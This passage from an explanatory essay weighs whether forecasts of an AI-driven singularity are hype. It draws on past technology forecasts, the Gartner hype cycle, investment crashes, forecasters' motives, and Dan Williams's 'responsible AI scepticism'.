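Critics may have picked failures because people remember them. Forecasters have also badly underrated some technologies. In the early 1980s the consultants McKinsey told the phone company AT&T to expect about 900,000 mobile phone users in the United States by 2000, and there were more than 100 million. In 2009 the International Energy Agency's main scenario had the world's solar capacity reaching 244 gigawatts in 2030. It passed that level in 2016 and exceeded 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. (The agency says its scenarios are not predictions, but governments and investors often used them that way.)

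Solar power has been both overhyped and underestimated. In 1979 President Carter set a goal of getting 20 per cent of American energy from the sun and other renewable sources by 2000, and the country fell far short. A critic writing in 2000 could have cited solar power as a case of hype, but by 2010 it was becoming the standard example of a technology that experts underestimate.

Recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd's own forecasts were also too low. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If the same rule held over longer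 periods, which nobody has tested, a sixteen-year forecast would come true in 16 to 48 years.

The set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one is its reference class, and a singularity forecast fits several:

- Among dated promises that one technology will transform most of life within a generation, nearly all have failed.
- Among technologies that came into use throughout the economy, such as steam, electricity and computers, all changed life greatly, usually over several decades.
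- Among recent forecasts of what AI will be able to do, most were too cautious.
- Since farming began, roughly ten thousand years ago, there have been over 600 periods of sixteen years, and perhaps two great changes in how people live, farming and industry. Neither happened within a single period.

The choice of comparison can decide the answer. Suppose a critic starts with a 1 in 20 chance, based on failed promises, and an enthusiast starts with 1 in 3, based on technologies that succeeded. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. The critic's odds rise from 1:19 to 5:19, a probability of 21 per cent, and the enthusiast's rise from 1:2 to 5:2, or 71 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they still disagree about whether the forecast is more likely than not.

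A singularity forecast has several premises, and each can be compared with different past cases. Recent AI forecasts are the best guide to whether models will keep improving over the next year or two. They are of little use for predicting how soon hospitals will reorganise around AI, and electric motors and self-driving cars are closer comparisons for that. When each premise is matched to suitable cases, the record of past hype is mostly evidence against rapid spread and unlimited benefits.

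### Does hype follow a cycle?

Many people expect any new technology to go through a "hype cycle", a curve that the research company Gartner introduced in 1995. Expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Sceptics often place AI just before the fall, while enthusiasts can answer that expectations always recover afterwards.

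The evidence supports neither side, because Gartner's "hype cycle" curve fits too few past technologies to predict what AI will do next. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 to 2016, which covered more than 200 technologies. Only a handful moved along the curve as predicted, and about 50 appeared for just one year. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through excitement, disappointment and then wide use. Many spread without a slump, and about six in ten of those that slumped never recovered. Harro van Lente and colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in 2013, and found that expectations rose and fell quite differently in each. These studies all depend on rough measures of excitement, such as press coverage or Gartner's own judgement.

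A financial crash does not show that a technology has failed. British investors put large sums into railways in the 1840s, and by 1850 railway shares had lost about two thirds of their peak value. Companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had authorised. Yet the network more than doubled in length between 1845 and 1850, and it changed where people lived, what they ate and how they told the time. Similarly, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, but the number of internet users kept rising, from about 400 million in 2000 to a billion in 2005.

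The enthusiasts of the 1990s were right about the internet, but many of them lost their money because they were wrong about the timing. *Dow 36,000*, a book published in 1999, argued that American share prices should more than triple within a few years. The Dow Jones index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021. A crash in AI shares would be a reason to doubt the companies' business plans and perhaps the nearer forecast dates, since AI development depends on investors' money. It would be much weaker evidence about what life will be like in 2042.

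### Why the forecasts persuade

Critics ask why intelligent people find these forecasts convincing when the record is so mixed. Nordmann thought that part of the appeal was their simplicity and optimism, which have long attracted people, but he considered the role of experts new. Specialists are quick to doubt extraordinary claims in their own field, but in a large project that joins several fields, an engineer has to take the physiologist's claims on trust, and the physiologist the engineer's. All of them want to believe that the parts will work wonderfully together, and so "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes".

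Fisher and Severini describe something similar in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts. But in a survey he helped to run, only 31 per cent of the people approached responded, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had organised. Fisher and Severini suspect that the singularity idea had already influenced the experts, so their answers only appeared to be independent evidence. This is plausible for the older surveys but explains less about the AI Impacts surveys, which invite researchers from the main academic conferences, though people who take such forecasts seriously may still be more likely to reply.

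They also argue that the dispute is more philosophical than technical. People disagree about whether intelligence must be biological, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether history has a direction. They consider the strongest forecast, that transformation is inevitable, closer to faith in technology than to science. That criticism is fair to writers who claim certainty, but it is too sweeping for the whole dispute, because METR's measurements at Anthropic are ordinary evidence and led many people to change their forecast dates within days.

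Other critics emphasise money. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) says AI companies flatter themselves by thinking they could end humanity, and adds that talk of imminent breakthroughs attracts investors to businesses that have yet to find a path to profit. Altman warned electricity companies about AI attacks on the grid while offering to sell them OpenAI's products. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the industry sets the terms of the debate and presents technical progress almost as a law of nature.

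An even older complaint is that these forecasts resemble religion. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, attended a conference of singularity enthusiasts in 2011 and wrote in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* that he grows suspicious whenever a prophet expects the greatest event in history within the prophet's own lifetime. He wished that someone would, for once, predict it for the year 7510, and his own forecast was that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be". However, Armstrong and Sotala found that the dates forecasters choose don't cluster around their own expected deaths. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares conferences on advanced AI to a church service for somebody else's faith, but he thinks most attendees are sincere.

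Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, combines these explanations in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He describes an ideology of technological salvation among Silicon Valley's billionaires and the thinkers they support. It treats every problem as solvable by technology, justifies endless growth for their companies, and offers an escape from all limits, including death. Becker also disputes the science behind the promises, especially those about settling space and uploading minds. These scientific objections weaken the forecasts more than his account of why people believe them does.

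### What motives can and cannot show

A person can believe something for bad reasons and still be right. People dreamed of flying and told religious stories about it for thousands of years before engineers built aeroplanes. The dream explains why so many inventors tried to fly and why the public believed some frauds, but it was never evidence that flight was impossible.

Motives matter when the only evidence is someone's word. If a company would announce that superintelligence is near whether or not it was true, the announcement makes the forecast neither more nor less likely, and its likelihood depends on the other evidence. A benchmark that outsiders can run, or a proof that a computer can check, is good evidence regardless of who profits from it.

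Sceptics can have financial motives too. The power companies that laughed at Strauss made their money by selling metered electricity. The investor Marc Andreessen accuses some people who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would protect them from competitors, but he profits when AI companies are free to grow. Since both sides can be accused of self-interest, these accusations don't show whose forecast is right.

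Todd's comparison helps test how much the motives distorted the forecasts. The heads of AI companies have the most to gain from optimism, but their forecasts were only slightly too optimistic. People with less at stake were too pessimistic, and by a wider margin. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes a related point about AI employees who say they fear for humanity. The writer distrusts the probabilities these employees quote, but thinks it is too easy for critics to dismiss every warning as a scare tactic.

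Believing a forecast can also help it come true. Chip makers kept to Moore's law partly because they planned around it, and Fisher and Severini argue that companies and governments that believe human-level AI is inevitable will race to build it first. Such a race brings more money and researchers into the field, so hype makes a near date somewhat more likely. But hype cannot overcome every obstacle. Decades of heavy government spending, for example, did not make nuclear power too cheap to meter.

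### Does speculation crowd out present problems?

Nordmann's most serious charge was that speculation does harm even if nobody can refute it. He argued that dreams of a magical transformation draw debate away from the real problems societies have with technologies already in use. Salvaggio wants policymakers to start with the most likely harms, such as automated systems that sort people into wrong or biased categories. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that the diversion suits AI companies, because talk about what AI might one day decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now.

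Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in 2025, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to human existence made people more worried about that threat but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which concerned them more throughout. But the experiments measured opinions, and attention to one risk could still take parliamentary time and research money from others, since both are limited. On the other hand, *The Other AIs* acknowledges that the alarm of September 2026 got more American lawmakers talking seriously about regulation.

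People who take the forecasts seriously reply that even a modest chance of rapid change justifies preparing for it. Suppose preparations would cost $1 billion and prevent $50 billion of damage if AI transformed the economy by 2042. If the chance of that were 10 per cent, they would prevent $5 billion of damage on average, well above their cost. At 1 per cent, they would prevent only $500 million, which is less than their cost. This argument can hold even if the forecast is improbable, but the chance must be more than tiny and the preparations must work, because otherwise anyone could justify a claim on public money by imagining a large enough disaster.

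Outside audits of AI companies, better protection against hacking and stronger unemployment insurance would help with present problems and also if change came fast, so the two sides don't always compete for the same money. They do conflict over measures that make sense only if superintelligence is near, such as a treaty to limit computing power, because these could be costly if the forecast is wrong.

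### Wrong about speed, right about direction

In November 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams set out what he calls responsible AI scepticism, a position between the forecasters and their critics. He accepts that AI is improving quickly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do. But he doubts that the largest and fastest change in history will happen within a few years, partly because claims that extraordinary rarely come true. He expects slower self-improvement, more uneven and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual effects on society than the forecasters do.

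He also thinks that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive, so sceptics should admit that the forecasters might be right, and that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He rejects the comparison with Elizabeth Holmes, who raised a fortune for a blood test that didn't work, because AI verifiably works in many fields. Even the best sceptical arguments don't refute the claim that AI will do more and more of the work of research and will change the world a great deal.

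The four historical cases suggest that a forecast can also get the direction wrong.

| Forecast | Expected | By late 2026 | Right direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity too cheap to meter | In Strauss's lifetime, he hoped (he died in 1974) | New reactors in the US cost more than old ones | No |
| Machines that can do any work a man can | 1985 | AI does much programming and some office work, but little manual work | Yes |
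| Molecular assemblers | 2020s | None exist | No sign yet |
| Driverless cars for ordinary journeys | March 2026 | Taxis in 14 US cities | Yes |

The two forecasts that got the direction right were about machines that kept getting better at their job, even if slowly. Reactors worked from the start, but their cost didn't fall as Strauss had hoped, and nobody had an assembler to improve. On this comparison, AI looks much more like the self-driving car than the assembler, since it already does useful work, and for years its abilities have improved and its price has fallen. This supports Williams's view of what AI can do. It gives less support to the promises of abundance. Like Strauss's, they assume that one very cheap input will make everything else cheap.

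Getting the direction of change right matters most to people whose decisions last for decades. A government designing a pension system has to plan at least forty years ahead, so it would have to allow for much the same changes even if they came twenty years later than the forecasters expect.
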